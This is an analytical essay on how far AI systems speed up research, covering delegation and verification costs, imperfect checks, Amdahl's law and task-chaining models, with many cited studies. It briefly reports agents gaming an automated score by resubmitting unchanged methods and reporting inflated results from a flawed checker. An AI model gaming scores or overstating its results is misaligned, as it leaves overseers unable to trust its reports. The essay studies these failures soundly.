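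These numbers are opinions about hypothetical laboratories. The respondents know their colleagues' work well, but they may credit the best-known people with results that depended on a large team or a large share of the computing power. Salaries and reputations could also lead them to give these people too much credit.

Applying the estimates to AI also requires knowing how quickly AI systems move up the human range. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt measures AI progress in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as the extra computing power needed to get the same performance without it. He guesses that ten times as much effective compute could provide three times as many copies of an AI system, each 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations better within a profession. A laboratory could choose other combinations, such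 as fewer copies of an even better system.

Greenblatt also expresses the gain in quality as a twentyfold improvement in rank, for example from the 2,000th best software engineer to the 100th. The same gain in standard deviations improves rank by a larger factor at higher levels of ability. In a profession of 2 million people, going from the median to one standard deviation above it moves a person from rank 1,000,000 to about 300,000, while going from three to four standard deviations above it moves a person from about 2,700 to 63. Greenblatt thinks that using standard deviations probably predicts progress that is too fast around the level of the best humans, and that using ranks predicts progress that is too slow beyond that level.

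Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 comes mainly from exams. GPT-4, which he puts at 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on tests with known human scores. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about one standard deviation higher than the model before it on competitive programming and on a mathematics contest. Other comparisons give higher numbers. The relation between brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations for ten times the computing power, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero suggests 2 to 4. Greenblatt describes the uncertainty as huge.

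Forethought's median assumptions imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research progress 4 times as fast, or 1.5 times as fast per doubling. When Forethought instead combined the AI Futures Project's survey with Greenblatt's estimates, it found that a tenfold increase makes progress only 2.2 times as fast, or 1.27 times per doubling. Forethought had originally calculated 1.5 instead of 2.2 for the tenfold increase, because it used the survey's 2.5 when the right comparison was 6.25. The correction shows how much the result depends on which laboratory one imagines as the starting point.

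Forethought concluded that it might have given too much weight to quality. It also doubted the lower figure because, combined with its other assumptions, that figure would make doubling effective training compute less useful than running twice as many copies of the old model.

A rough combination of the published numbers gives a similar answer. If one standard deviation is worth a factor of 1.5, as in Forethought's example, Greenblatt's 1.2 standard deviations are worth about 1.6. Three times as many copies multiply that by another 1.5, for a total of 2.4 before any gain in speed. This agreement doesn't justify much confidence, because a standard deviation among people who take a university entrance exam is not the same as one among researchers at an AI laboratory, who are highly selected. Redwood Research acknowledges that its estimate mixes the two populations.

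### AI systems have different strengths from people

All these conversions treat a better AI system as if it were a better person. In people, abilities tend to go together, so someone who does very well on a mathematics exam is probably also better than average at other parts of research. An AI system can do very well on the same exam and still be poor at choosing research problems. Gains can differ widely even between exams. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by about 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and 1.9 on a calculus exam.

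In Shockley's model, a human scientist with a two-thirds chance of success at each of the eight stages would publish a result from about 4 percent of attempts. An AI system that was perfect at seven stages but found a good problem only 5 percent of the time would succeed in 5 percent of attempts. It would far outperform the scientist on almost any test, yet be only about 1.3 times as productive per attempt. Raising its success rate at finding problems from 5 to 10 percent would double its output but barely change its average score across the stages. Further work on the other seven stages would not increase its output.

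Uneven strengths can also help. Greenblatt expects that AI systems may be far better than any human at some parts of the work by the time they match top experts overall. A comparison with people underestimates an AI system that can use a strength to work around a weakness, for instance by testing thousands of ideas instead of picking a good one. Testing that many ideas works only if each test takes few resources and the system can recognise a good result.

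Copies of one model also tend to share its strengths and weaknesses, and converting quality into a number of researchers leaves this out. In a human laboratory, a researcher with good taste can choose problems for colleagues who are better at carrying out experiments. A thousand copies of one model may all favour the same unpromising idea, although different instructions can make them vary somewhat.

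The comparison with Einstein has a related weakness. One reader of the forum post suggested that evolution had little reason to make people good at abstract physics, so a small change in the brain could bring a large improvement. AI developers already train their models heavily on abstract problems, so they may have fewer such changes left to find.

Greenblatt proposes another method that relies less on the spread of human ability. It measures how long AI systems take to go from the level of a median employee at an AI company to that of its best few researchers, and projects the same trend forward. If they took two years at the normal rate of progress, five more years' worth of progress would add 2.5 times that gap. The projection could use a direct measure of research, such as how much algorithmic progress a system gets from a given amount of computing power. Forecasters can apply this method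 to real data only once AI systems have covered most of the range between those two levels.

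## When does handing work to an AI pay, and how much does checking cost?

Suppose a task takes a researcher *h* hours by hand, instructing an AI system and checking its work takes *c* hours, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. Suppose also that the researcher notices any failure and then does the task by hand. The expected time with the AI is *c* + (1 − *p*)*h*, because the researcher always spends *c* hours and spends another *h* hours whenever the AI fails.

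Delegation saves time only if this total is less than *h*, so *p* must exceed *c*/*h*. For example, if instructing and checking take a quarter as long as doing the task by hand, the AI must succeed more than a quarter of the time. Even if the AI always succeeds, the researcher still spends *c* hours on each task, so the work can be at most *h*/*c* times as fast. The table shows two illustrative cases for a task that takes eight hours by hand.

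| Time to instruct and check | Expected time at 90% success | Expected time at 99% success | Gain from the better AI | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.08 hours | 1.35 times | 4 times |
| 24 minutes | 1.2 hours | 0.48 hours | 2.5 times | 20 times |

The better AI fails a tenth as often in both cases. When instructing and checking take two hours, failures account for only 0.8 of the 2.8 hours, so eliminating nearly all of them doesn't save much. When instructing and checking take 24 minutes, failures account for two-thirds of the total. Late gains in reliability therefore matter much more when instructing and checking take little time.

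In the model, a one-percent rise in the success rate *p* increases the number of tasks finished per hour by *p* times the current speed-up, in percent. This elasticity is about 2.6 at 90 percent success with two hours of instructing and checking, and 6 with 24 minutes. At 50 percent success and two hours, it is only 0.67. Output rises by a larger percentage than the success rate once the success rate is more than halfway between the break-even point and 100 percent, which means above 62.5 percent in the two-hour case.

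Below the break-even point, improvements in the AI add nothing to output because the researcher keeps doing the task by hand. Beyond it, the time saved grows steadily from zero, so output doesn't jump when the AI crosses that point.

The gain can be larger if the AI becomes reliable enough that the researcher stops checking every result. Suppose the two hours consist of half an hour of instructing and an hour and a half of checking, and each missed mistake eventually wastes 40 hours. Skipping the check then saves time on average once the success rate passes about 95 percent. At 99 percent, the expected time without a check is 0.9 hours, so going from 90 to 99 percent makes the work 3.1 times as fast, compared with 1.35 times if the researcher keeps checking. If a missed mistake wastes 400 hours because colleagues build on it, skipping the check saves time only above 99.6 percent.

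In practice, *c* covers many kinds of work. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes a set-up in which an AI agent runs experiments for hours or days. The researcher first supplies a question, evaluation criteria, data and notes on what has already failed, and answers the agent's questions about scope. Afterwards the researcher has to verify the results, confirm they are original and decide which ones are worth publishing. The longest session ran for more than 20 hours without human intervention, but Zimmer and colleagues still think high certainty requires the researcher's own rigorous review.

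### Trying again after a failure

When the AI fails at a task, the researcher can ask it to try again instead of doing the task by hand. If attempts are independent and each takes *c* hours, the expected time to a success is *c*/*p*. Whenever delegating saves time, retrying is faster on average than taking over after the first failure.

If an AI can make unlimited independent attempts, output per hour is proportional to its success rate, *p*. Going from 90 to 99 percent success then adds only 10 percent to output, even if checking takes very little time. The 2.5-fold gain in the table thus depends on failures taking a lot of time, which they do when a person has to do the work.

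However, METR's repeated runs showed that attempts at the same task are usually far from independent. When the AI lacks an ability the task requires, both attempts fail, and the researcher has to check each one and then still do the eight hours of work.

### An early estimate for professional work

In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied both versions of this calculation. They tested AI models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had drawn from their own work. For 220 of these tasks, experts compared the AI's deliverable with a professional's without being told which was which. The calculation counts a task as a success if the expert preferred the AI's version.

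The tasks took professionals 404 minutes on average, by their own estimates, and reviewing an AI deliverable took 109 minutes. Handing over a task therefore saves time on average only if the AI succeeds more than about 27 percent of the time. The table shows how many times as fast the work would be with each model.

| Model | Success rate | Ignoring review and rework | One attempt, then by hand | Repeated attempts |
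|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produced a deliverable 90 times as fast as a professional, but using it made the work only 12 percent faster once review and rework were included. Using GPT-4o would have slowed people down, and repeated attempts would have slowed them further. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the success rate tripled, while the speed of the whole process rose by 29 percent. GPT-5 took several times as long to run as GPT-4o, but this hardly mattered because it still needed only a few minutes.

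All four models are now old, and current ones would succeed more often. A model as quick as GPT-5, given one attempt at each task, would have to succeed about 78 percent of the time to double the speed of work. If it always succeeded, the work would be 3.6 times as fast, and only quicker review could raise that limit.

OpenAI's estimate may be too low because it sets a high standard for success. Other experts rated the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's and most often judged them acceptable but weaker. Only about 29 percent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If users accepted every deliverable that was fit for use, they would have to redo roughly 18 percent of GPT-5's deliverables instead of 61 percent, and the work would be about 2.2 times as fast.

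Other omissions make the estimate too high. The test supplied complete instructions, so the estimate leaves out the time needed to write them, and GPT-5 did worse with shorter, vaguer ones. Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3 percent of GPT-5's failures and occurred in about one deliverable in 55. With one attempt per task, GPT-5 saved about 43 minutes per task. If reviewers missed every catastrophic mistake, and each one lost an average of 40 hours, those losses would cancel the saving.

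### Checks that make mistakes

So far the researcher has recognised every failure. Suppose instead that an AI produces 100 results, of which 20 are right, and that a check passes 95 percent of right results and 10 percent of wrong ones. The check passes 19 right results and 8 wrong ones, so 70 percent of the 27 that pass are right. If a better AI gets 40 of the 100 right, the same check passes 38 right results and 6 wrong ones, so 86 percent of the 44 that pass are right.

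The better AI gives researchers twice as many usable right results and misleads them with fewer wrong ones. If a wrong result does as much harm as a right one does good, the net benefit rises from 11 to 32 results, almost threefold. If a wrong result does twice as much harm, the net benefit rises from 3 to 26, almost ninefold. Doubling the AI's success rate can therefore much more than double research output, especially if the old system was barely worth using.

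A better check can improve trust in the accepted results about as much as a better AI can. If the check passed only 5 percent of wrong results, 83 percent of the old AI's accepted results would be right, but there would still be only 19 right results.

This calculation assumes that a better AI's mistakes are as easy to spot as its predecessor's. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on hard-to-supervise tasks, an AI's research can look compelling and still contain critical errors that both people and AI agents miss. Suppose the check passes 30 percent of the better AI's wrong results because they are more convincing. It then passes 38 right results, twice as many as before, and 18 wrong ones. This means 68 percent of the results that pass are right, a slightly smaller share than before.

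Experts often disagree about quality as well. In OpenAI's test, two experts who compared the same pair of deliverables agreed 71 percent of the time. An automated grader agreed with the experts almost as often, 66 percent of the time. The grader is therefore a cheap substitute for an expert, but because experts disagree this often, its agreement with an expert is weak evidence that a deliverable is good.

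A correct result may also be useless. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a project that used AI to search for solutions to 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The search produced 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful. Checking only the mathematics would have meant accepting about five times as many solutions as were meaningful.

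### Why many attempts need a reliable check

Cheap AI lets researchers try a hard problem many times. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being right and attempts are independent, 100 attempts include at least one right answer 63 percent of the time. But the check described above would pass, on average, about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so a researcher who picked an accepted answer at random would be right only 9 percent of the time. With 1,000 attempts, about ten times as many right and wrong answers would pass, and the share of right answers would stay at 9 percent.

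If the check passed only one in a thousand wrong answers, 91 percent of the accepted answers would be right. Making many attempts is therefore useful if the check passes wrong answers much less often than the AI produces right ones. Harder problems need a more reliable check because the AI gets them right less often.

The best-known successes of this approach had such a check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, gives the examples of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which generate many programs and run each one to see how well it works. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof, so nobody needs to trust the AI that wrote it.

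Outside such areas, checking often means redoing part of the work. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 percent had published code, but only 38 percent had published the random seeds or execution records that others would need to reproduce a run. Likewise, only 38 percent had reported any method for checking whether results were new. The sample is small and some of the classifications required judgement, but better documentation would be an easy way to reduce the work outsiders must do to check results.

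Formal proofs can also mislead, because Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its assumptions but not that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a project in which a shortcut in a definition let 34 of 71 tasks pass Lean without a real proof. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

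### The same model with and without an automatic score

Two projects from 2026 used Claude Opus 4.8 for research, one on problems that a computer could score and the other on open-ended questions.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in smaller AI models, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single graphics processor. A separate program scored the resulting model on several tests and rejected methods that made it noticeably less capable. The agents could see one another's scores and build on them.

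The agents tried about 150 methods for each behaviour. For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring method also reduced the behaviour on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with AI safety experience to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher.

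These results come from Anthropic's own researchers and collaborators, and the comparison with people was tilted towards the agents because the human researchers couldn't test their ideas and revise them. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be partly luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They classified 39 of 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score. One of the repeats reached the top three for its behaviour.

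The quality of the check also mattered here. Methods that agents had optimised on only one test did not work well elsewhere, so the project needed three to five different tests for each behaviour. People had to choose and validate these tests before the agents could start. This preparation takes the same time however many methods the agents try, so the time per method falls as they try more. If preparation took 300 hours, for example, that would be two hours per method for 150 methods and 12 minutes per method for 1,500.

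Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. No program could score the answers. An agent had six days to work on each question, with $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

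The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised poorly justified choices of data, conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence and writing that was hard to understand. The agents had started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' own first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak tests. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

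The papers were still bad after feedback from AI reviewers. The reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but listed them alongside numerous minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when the papers needed better experiments. Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether the AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, because the reviewers judged only two papers, both bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

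The experts needed days for their reviews, so *c* in the delegation model was large. Neither attempt succeeded, so delegation was not worthwhile, although the authors found a few minor results interesting. The time needed for review also explains why the study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions their own way, both of which may have made them harsher.

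An automatic score probably explains part of the difference between the two projects, because the agents could use it to see within an hour or so whether an idea was worth pursuing. It cannot explain all of the difference, because the open-ended questions also required the agents to decide what evidence would answer them, and the standard was a top conference paper instead of an improvement on existing tests. How far the first project's success carries over to AI development as a whole depends on how much of that development consists of improving measurable scores, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much does.

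### When reviewers cannot keep up

Gusev and Bernal Neira, researchers at Purdue University, gave large groups of AI agents broad topics in optimisation and physical science, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making useful progress. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks the agents, mostly running on Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had produced enough material for 45 potential papers and 8 programmes of laboratory experiments.

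The authors estimate that checking each of these 53 items for correctness, novelty and usefulness would take at least three working days. Checking them all would therefore take one person at least 159 working days, or more than seven months of full-time work. The authors found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they had not checked most of the claims closely enough to say how much of the work is correct or new.

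The subscriptions for the models cost $800 a month, and the usage would have cost more than $15,000 at the standard price per token. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, 160 eight-hour days of review would cost about $190,000. If someone had to review everything, making the model free would lower the total cost by about 7 percent, while halving the time it takes to check the results would lower it by almost half.

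An imperfect check can inflate apparent output. In one episode from the project, agents built a program to certify lower bounds for a standard collection of 289 optimisation problems, and reported success on 269. Another agent later found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. After repairs, 188 of the original certificates remained valid, and further work raised the number to 203. None of the rejected bounds turned out to be false, but the agents had not proved them. Agents found the problem before the two researchers or anyone else had looked at the work.

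Checking AI output also takes up some of the time that AI saves in ordinary research. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, which covered 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Among those who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

For the other 54 percent, checking takes a quarter of the saved time or less. The survey suggests checking reduces the benefit for most of these scientists but doesn't cancel it. The survey relies on the scientists' own estimates and leaves out those who saved no time, some of whom may have given up on AI because checking took too long. The scientists may also choose tasks that are easy to check, in which case the checking burden would grow if they delegated more.

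Delays can be much longer in experimental science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how the microbiologist José Penadés asked Co-Scientist, the company's AI research agent, how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. His team had spent most of a decade working out the answer and had not published it. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top. A laboratory that did not know the answer could have saved years by testing that explanation first, but it would still have had to run the experiments to confirm it.

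Mathematics journals and reviewers may already have more papers to check. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, found 33.5 percent more mathematics preprints in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. The number was about 12 percent higher than trends in other fields predicted. AI's role is inferred from the timing, and nobody knows how many of the additional papers contain correct and useful results.

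### Will checking become the scarce input?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that these are early signs of a general shift. They expect people's capacity to verify work to become the main limit on economic growth as AI makes work cheaper to produce. They compare the cost of automating each task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the cost of verifying the work, which depends on human time and so falls much more slowly, if at all.

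In their model, the cost of verifying a task equals the checker's wage multiplied by the time until a mistake becomes apparent, divided by the checker's experience. A compiler reports some programming errors within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was good. Experienced people can often spot a bad result sooner, but they charge more. If an expert checks twice as fast as a novice for three times the wage, each check costs 50 percent more than the novice's.

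A task counts as safe to hand over if AI can do it for less than a person's wage and a person can afford to check the result. Catalini and colleagues call the proportion of such tasks the verifiable share. Only this share of AI labour adds to useful work, and the rest consumes resources and creates hidden risks. The useful work then combines with human steering and checking according to

effective labour = (human steering and checking)^(1 − α) × (human and verified AI work)^α,

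where α is between zero and one. Suppose that α is 0.5, that people's steering and checking stay fixed, and that AI does nearly all the other work. Ten times as much AI labour then produces 3.2 times as much effective labour. If the verifiable share halves at the same time, because the additional AI labour goes into tasks that are harder to check, the increase is only 2.2 times.

Catalini and colleagues go further and claim that verification strictly caps the value people get from AI. This equation alone doesn't imply a cap. As long as the verifiable share doesn't shrink too fast, more AI labour keeps increasing effective labour, with diminishing returns. A strict cap would require each additional result to take a fixed amount of human time, as in the delegation model, where the speed-up cannot exceed *h*/*c*.

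Their conclusion is also partly a matter of how they define checking. Once a check becomes a measurable procedure, such as an automatic software test, they count it as work that AI can do rather than as verification. The remaining verification is scarce because it includes only the checks that nobody has automated yet. For research, the important factor is how quickly checks become measurable in this way.

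Gusev and Bernal Neira expect AI to take over a good deal of checking. Translating OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and checking it took only 17 hours, but mathematicians still had to establish whether the formal statement matched the claim. AI can also do checks that people usually skip because they take too long. In one project, an agent tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them.

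In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, human reviewers found only between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into manuscripts. An AI reviewer could therefore miss many errors and still be as good as human reviewers, at much lower cost.

Catalini and colleagues object that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because similar systems share blind spots. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 results are right, 70 percent of the results that pass the first check are right. A second check that is equally accurate and fully independent would raise that share to 96 percent, while one that made exactly the same mistakes would leave it at 70. Existing AI reviewers seem closer to the second case, since one experiment found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent ones. Adding another copy of the same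 model is therefore much less useful than adding a person, a formal proof, a rerun of the computation or a model from another developer.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also propose measuring how good the AI's checking is by having experts review a random sample of results. If the experts examine 60 results and find no errors, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of all the results are wrong. To establish an error rate below 0.5 percent, they would have to examine about 600. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of results, so this kind of checking doesn't limit output the way a full review does. However, it doesn't show which of the unexamined results are wrong, and it works only if the experts recognise errors when they see them.

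A better model helps more if it also reduces the time spent on checking. In the eight-hour example with a 90 percent success rate, halving the two hours of instructing and checking reduces the expected time from 2.8 to 1.8 hours, which saves more time than raising the success rate to 99 percent. Halving only the failure rate raises the researcher's output by 17 percent, while also halving the time for instructing and checking doubles it.

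## What if AI improves only some parts of research?

AI speeds up some parts of a research project, such as programming, but other parts, such as deciding whether a surprising result is real, still take people as long as before. The slow parts limit how much AI can speed up the whole project, just as the time spent instructing and checking an AI limits the time saved by giving it a single task.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast. That share now takes 100 × *s*/*k* days, and the rest still takes 100 × (1 − *s*) days. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole project:

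1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much one faster component speeds up a whole machine. The cases in the table are illustrative.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed of that work | Length of the project | Speed-up of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 times | 52 days | 1.9 times |
| 60% | 50 times | 41.2 days | 2.4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 36 days | 2.8 times |
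| 90% | takes almost no time | 10 days | 10 times |
| 95% | takes almost no time | 5 days | 20 times |

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and an AI can do 60 percent of the work five times as fast as people do. The project then takes 52 days, which is 1.9 times as fast. An AI that did the same 60 percent 50 times as fast as people would raise the overall speedup only to 2.4 times. No further gain in the AI's speed could raise it above 2.5, because the other 40 days of work remain. Extending the slower AI to 80 percent of the work helps more, raising the speedup to 2.8 times.

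The last two rows differ by only five days of work, but removing those days doubles output because it shortens the project from ten days to five. If AI did 60 percent of the work almost instantly, removing another five days would shorten the project from 40 days to 35 and raise output by 14 percent.

When AI gets 1 percent faster at the tasks it already does, output rises by 1 percent times AI's share of the project's current length. This elasticity is 0.23 in the first row and 0.03 in the second, and it cannot exceed one. So if ability means speed at a fixed set of tasks, output cannot rise faster than ability. It can only do so if better AI also takes on work that people did before.

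The right way to measure *s* depends on whose time is scarce. If an agent runs experiments overnight while the researcher sleeps, a faster agent may produce results sooner without saving the researcher any time.

### The developers' own figures

In one of Anthropic's tests, its models try to speed up code that trains an AI model. Anthropic reports that the speed-up they achieve has risen from about 3 times to about 52 times. If such code originally took up a tenth of a project's time, this improvement would make the whole project only about 3 percent faster. If it took up nine-tenths, the project would go 3.4 times as fast. The real effect is probably smaller in both cases, because engineers have already optimised the code that laboratories use every day.

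Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. If this were a share of working time, and the work Claude leads took people no time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 1.35 times. Under the same assumptions, raising the share from 26 to 51 percent would make research about 1.5 times as fast as it was at 26 percent, and raising it to 76 percent would about double the speed reached at 51 percent.

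This calculation is only a rough guide. It leaves out Claude's help with the other 74 percent of the work, and Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting them. On the other hand, supervision takes time, and the tasks Claude leads may be shorter than the rest. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

Amdahl's law can also be used to check the staff's estimate that AI makes them around 12 times as productive. To make them that productive on a fixed set of work, AI would have to cut the time it takes by about 92 percent. The staff may have been counting extra work that they would never have done by hand, which is worth less to them than the work they would have done anyway.

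OpenAI reported in September 2026 that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Suppose that 100 such tasks would take people 600 hours by hand, that instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour per task, and that half the tasks need a one-hour intervention. People then spend 100 hours on them, so the work goes six times as fast. With a model that needed half as many interventions, it would go eight times as fast, and with one that needed none, twelve times. OpenAI's figure leaves out failed tasks, which may take even more of people's time.

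### When researchers spend the saved time on other tasks

Researchers can use the time AI saves them to finish sooner or to do the remaining work more carefully. The extra care may be worth more if one badly done step can ruin the result.

In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of this kind of production, the qualities of all the steps multiply. He named the model after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor as pointing out that making one step more reliable raises the value of improving all the others. For example, if nine steps of a ten-step project each succeed 90 percent of the time, raising the tenth from 90 to 99 percent adds 3.5 successful projects per hundred attempts. If the other nine each succeed 99 percent of the time,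 the same improvement adds 8.2.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this model to a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker divides the time among the remaining tasks and does each better. Suppose a researcher divides their time equally among five tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. If an AI takes over one task and does it exactly as well as the researcher did, each of the other four gets 25 percent more time. Output rises by a factor of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, compared with 1.25 under Amdahl's law. The AI would be worth using even if it did its task only 41 percent as well as the researcher.

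These numbers depend on how much extra time improves the work. If quality rises only with the square root of the time spent, output goes up by a factor of 1.6. If the researcher was already doing the other tasks as well as possible, the extra time doesn't improve those tasks.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms cannot decide what to automate one task at a time, because automating one task changes the benefit of automating the others. They also find that automating several tasks together can be worthwhile when automating them one at a time would not be. As a result, the use of AI may rise in jumps even as its quality improves smoothly.

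### How a small improvement can move several steps to AI

The order of the steps can produce similar jumps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of required steps. A person who uses AI for a single step has to check its output. But AI can do several consecutive steps in a chain, using the result of each in the next, so that a person checks only the final result. A data scientist might have AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then check only the report.

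In this model, adding a step to a chain takes no extra checking time but makes the chain more likely to fail. When it fails, the AI has to start again. If one attempt takes a person *t* hours to manage, the person's expected time per success is *t* divided by the product of the success rates of all the steps.

It can therefore make sense to give AI a step that a person does better. Suppose a job has three steps, and AI succeeds 95 percent of the time at the first and third but only 80 percent of the time at the second. A person needs an hour to manage each AI attempt, whether it covers one step or all three, and an hour to do the second step by hand. For the second step alone, working by hand is faster, because using AI would take 1.25 hours of the person's time on average. But the whole job then takes 3.1 hours, because the person has to manage the first and third steps separately. If AI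 does all three steps in one chain, the job takes only 1.4 hours.

In the February 2026 version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues use a job with two steps to show how a small improvement can suddenly become valuable. The first step is short but hard for AI, and it requires a highly skilled worker. The second is long, simple and easy for AI. They measure the AI's quality by its chance of completing a step of standard difficulty, and cost by wages multiplied by time.

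- Below a quality of 0.25, people do both steps, at a cost of 18.
- Between 0.25 and 0.77, AI helps with the second step, and the cost falls slowly to about 12.5.
- Above 0.77, AI does both steps in one chain, and the cost falls steeply towards 2.

In this example, raising quality from 0.70 to 0.77 reduces the cost by about 3 percent. Raising it another 0.07, to 0.84, reduces the cost by 46 percent. A 1 percent improvement in quality reduces the cost by about 0.2 percent just below the threshold and about 7 percent just above it. Someone who measured the benefit just below the threshold would badly underestimate the benefit of the next improvement.

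The size of the jump depends on the assumption that checking a long chain takes no more time or skill than checking its last step. In the example, a low-skilled worker approves the result of both steps, including the one that used to require an expert. The assumption may be reasonable for a computer program with good tests. In research, someone who reads only the final report may not notice that the agent chose the wrong data three steps earlier. If the checker has to look at every step, longer chains save much less.

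Steps that AI cannot do also add more time in the middle of a job than at the end. Demirer and colleagues consider a ten-step job in which AI always succeeds at five steps and succeeds only a tenth of the time at the other five. Each step takes 5 units of time by hand, and managing AI takes 1. The whole job takes 50 units by hand. With AI, it takes 30 if easy and hard steps alternate, and 26 if all the easy steps come first, because they can then form one chain that is managed only once. The human interventions that OpenAI reports may break up chains in the same way, so removing them could save more time than the interventions themselves take.

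Data on the use of AI at work fit parts of the theory. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which tasks AI can do with Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. AI does consecutive steps far more often than chance predicts, and it is more likely to do a given step if it also does the neighbouring ones. When the steps that AI can do are scattered through a job, people use AI for fewer of them. The researchers had to use a language model to generate the order of tasks in many occupations, but they found similar patterns in business processes that practitioners had put in order. Because the data show only where people use AI at one time, they don't show whether its benefits jump when a model crosses a threshold.

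### How strong are the weak links?

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs fixed amounts of each kind of work, so more programming, for example, can't make up for too little careful thought. Economists use a more flexible model in which more of one kind of work can partly make up for less of another. They call the tasks weak links if unlimited amounts of some would still leave output limited by the others.

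Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies this idea to a laboratory with a fixed budget. Machines do some tasks and people do the rest, and the laboratory's progress is an average of its results across all tasks. The parameter *θ* sets the kind of average. At *θ* = 1 it is the ordinary average, in which strong tasks fully compensate for weak ones. At *θ* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which low values count for much more. As *θ* falls without limit, the weakest task alone determines the result. Kremer's multiplied qualities correspond to *θ* = 0, the lowest value at which improving a single task without limit can still raise output without limit.

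An earlier study that Jones co-wrote estimated a typical *θ* of about −1 across hundreds of scientific fields. It compared teams whose members differed in ability, so applying the estimate to machines requires assuming that they combine with people in a similar way to human teammates.

In the model, the elasticity of progress with respect to machine productivity equals machines' share of research spending. About a third of US research spending goes to things other than labour. If all of that third went to machines, making them 10 percent more productive would speed up progress by about 3 percent. AI accounts for only part of this third, which also includes buildings, materials and laboratory equipment. As under Amdahl's law, a 1 percent gain in AI productivity cannot speed up progress by more than 1 percent unless AI also takes over new tasks.

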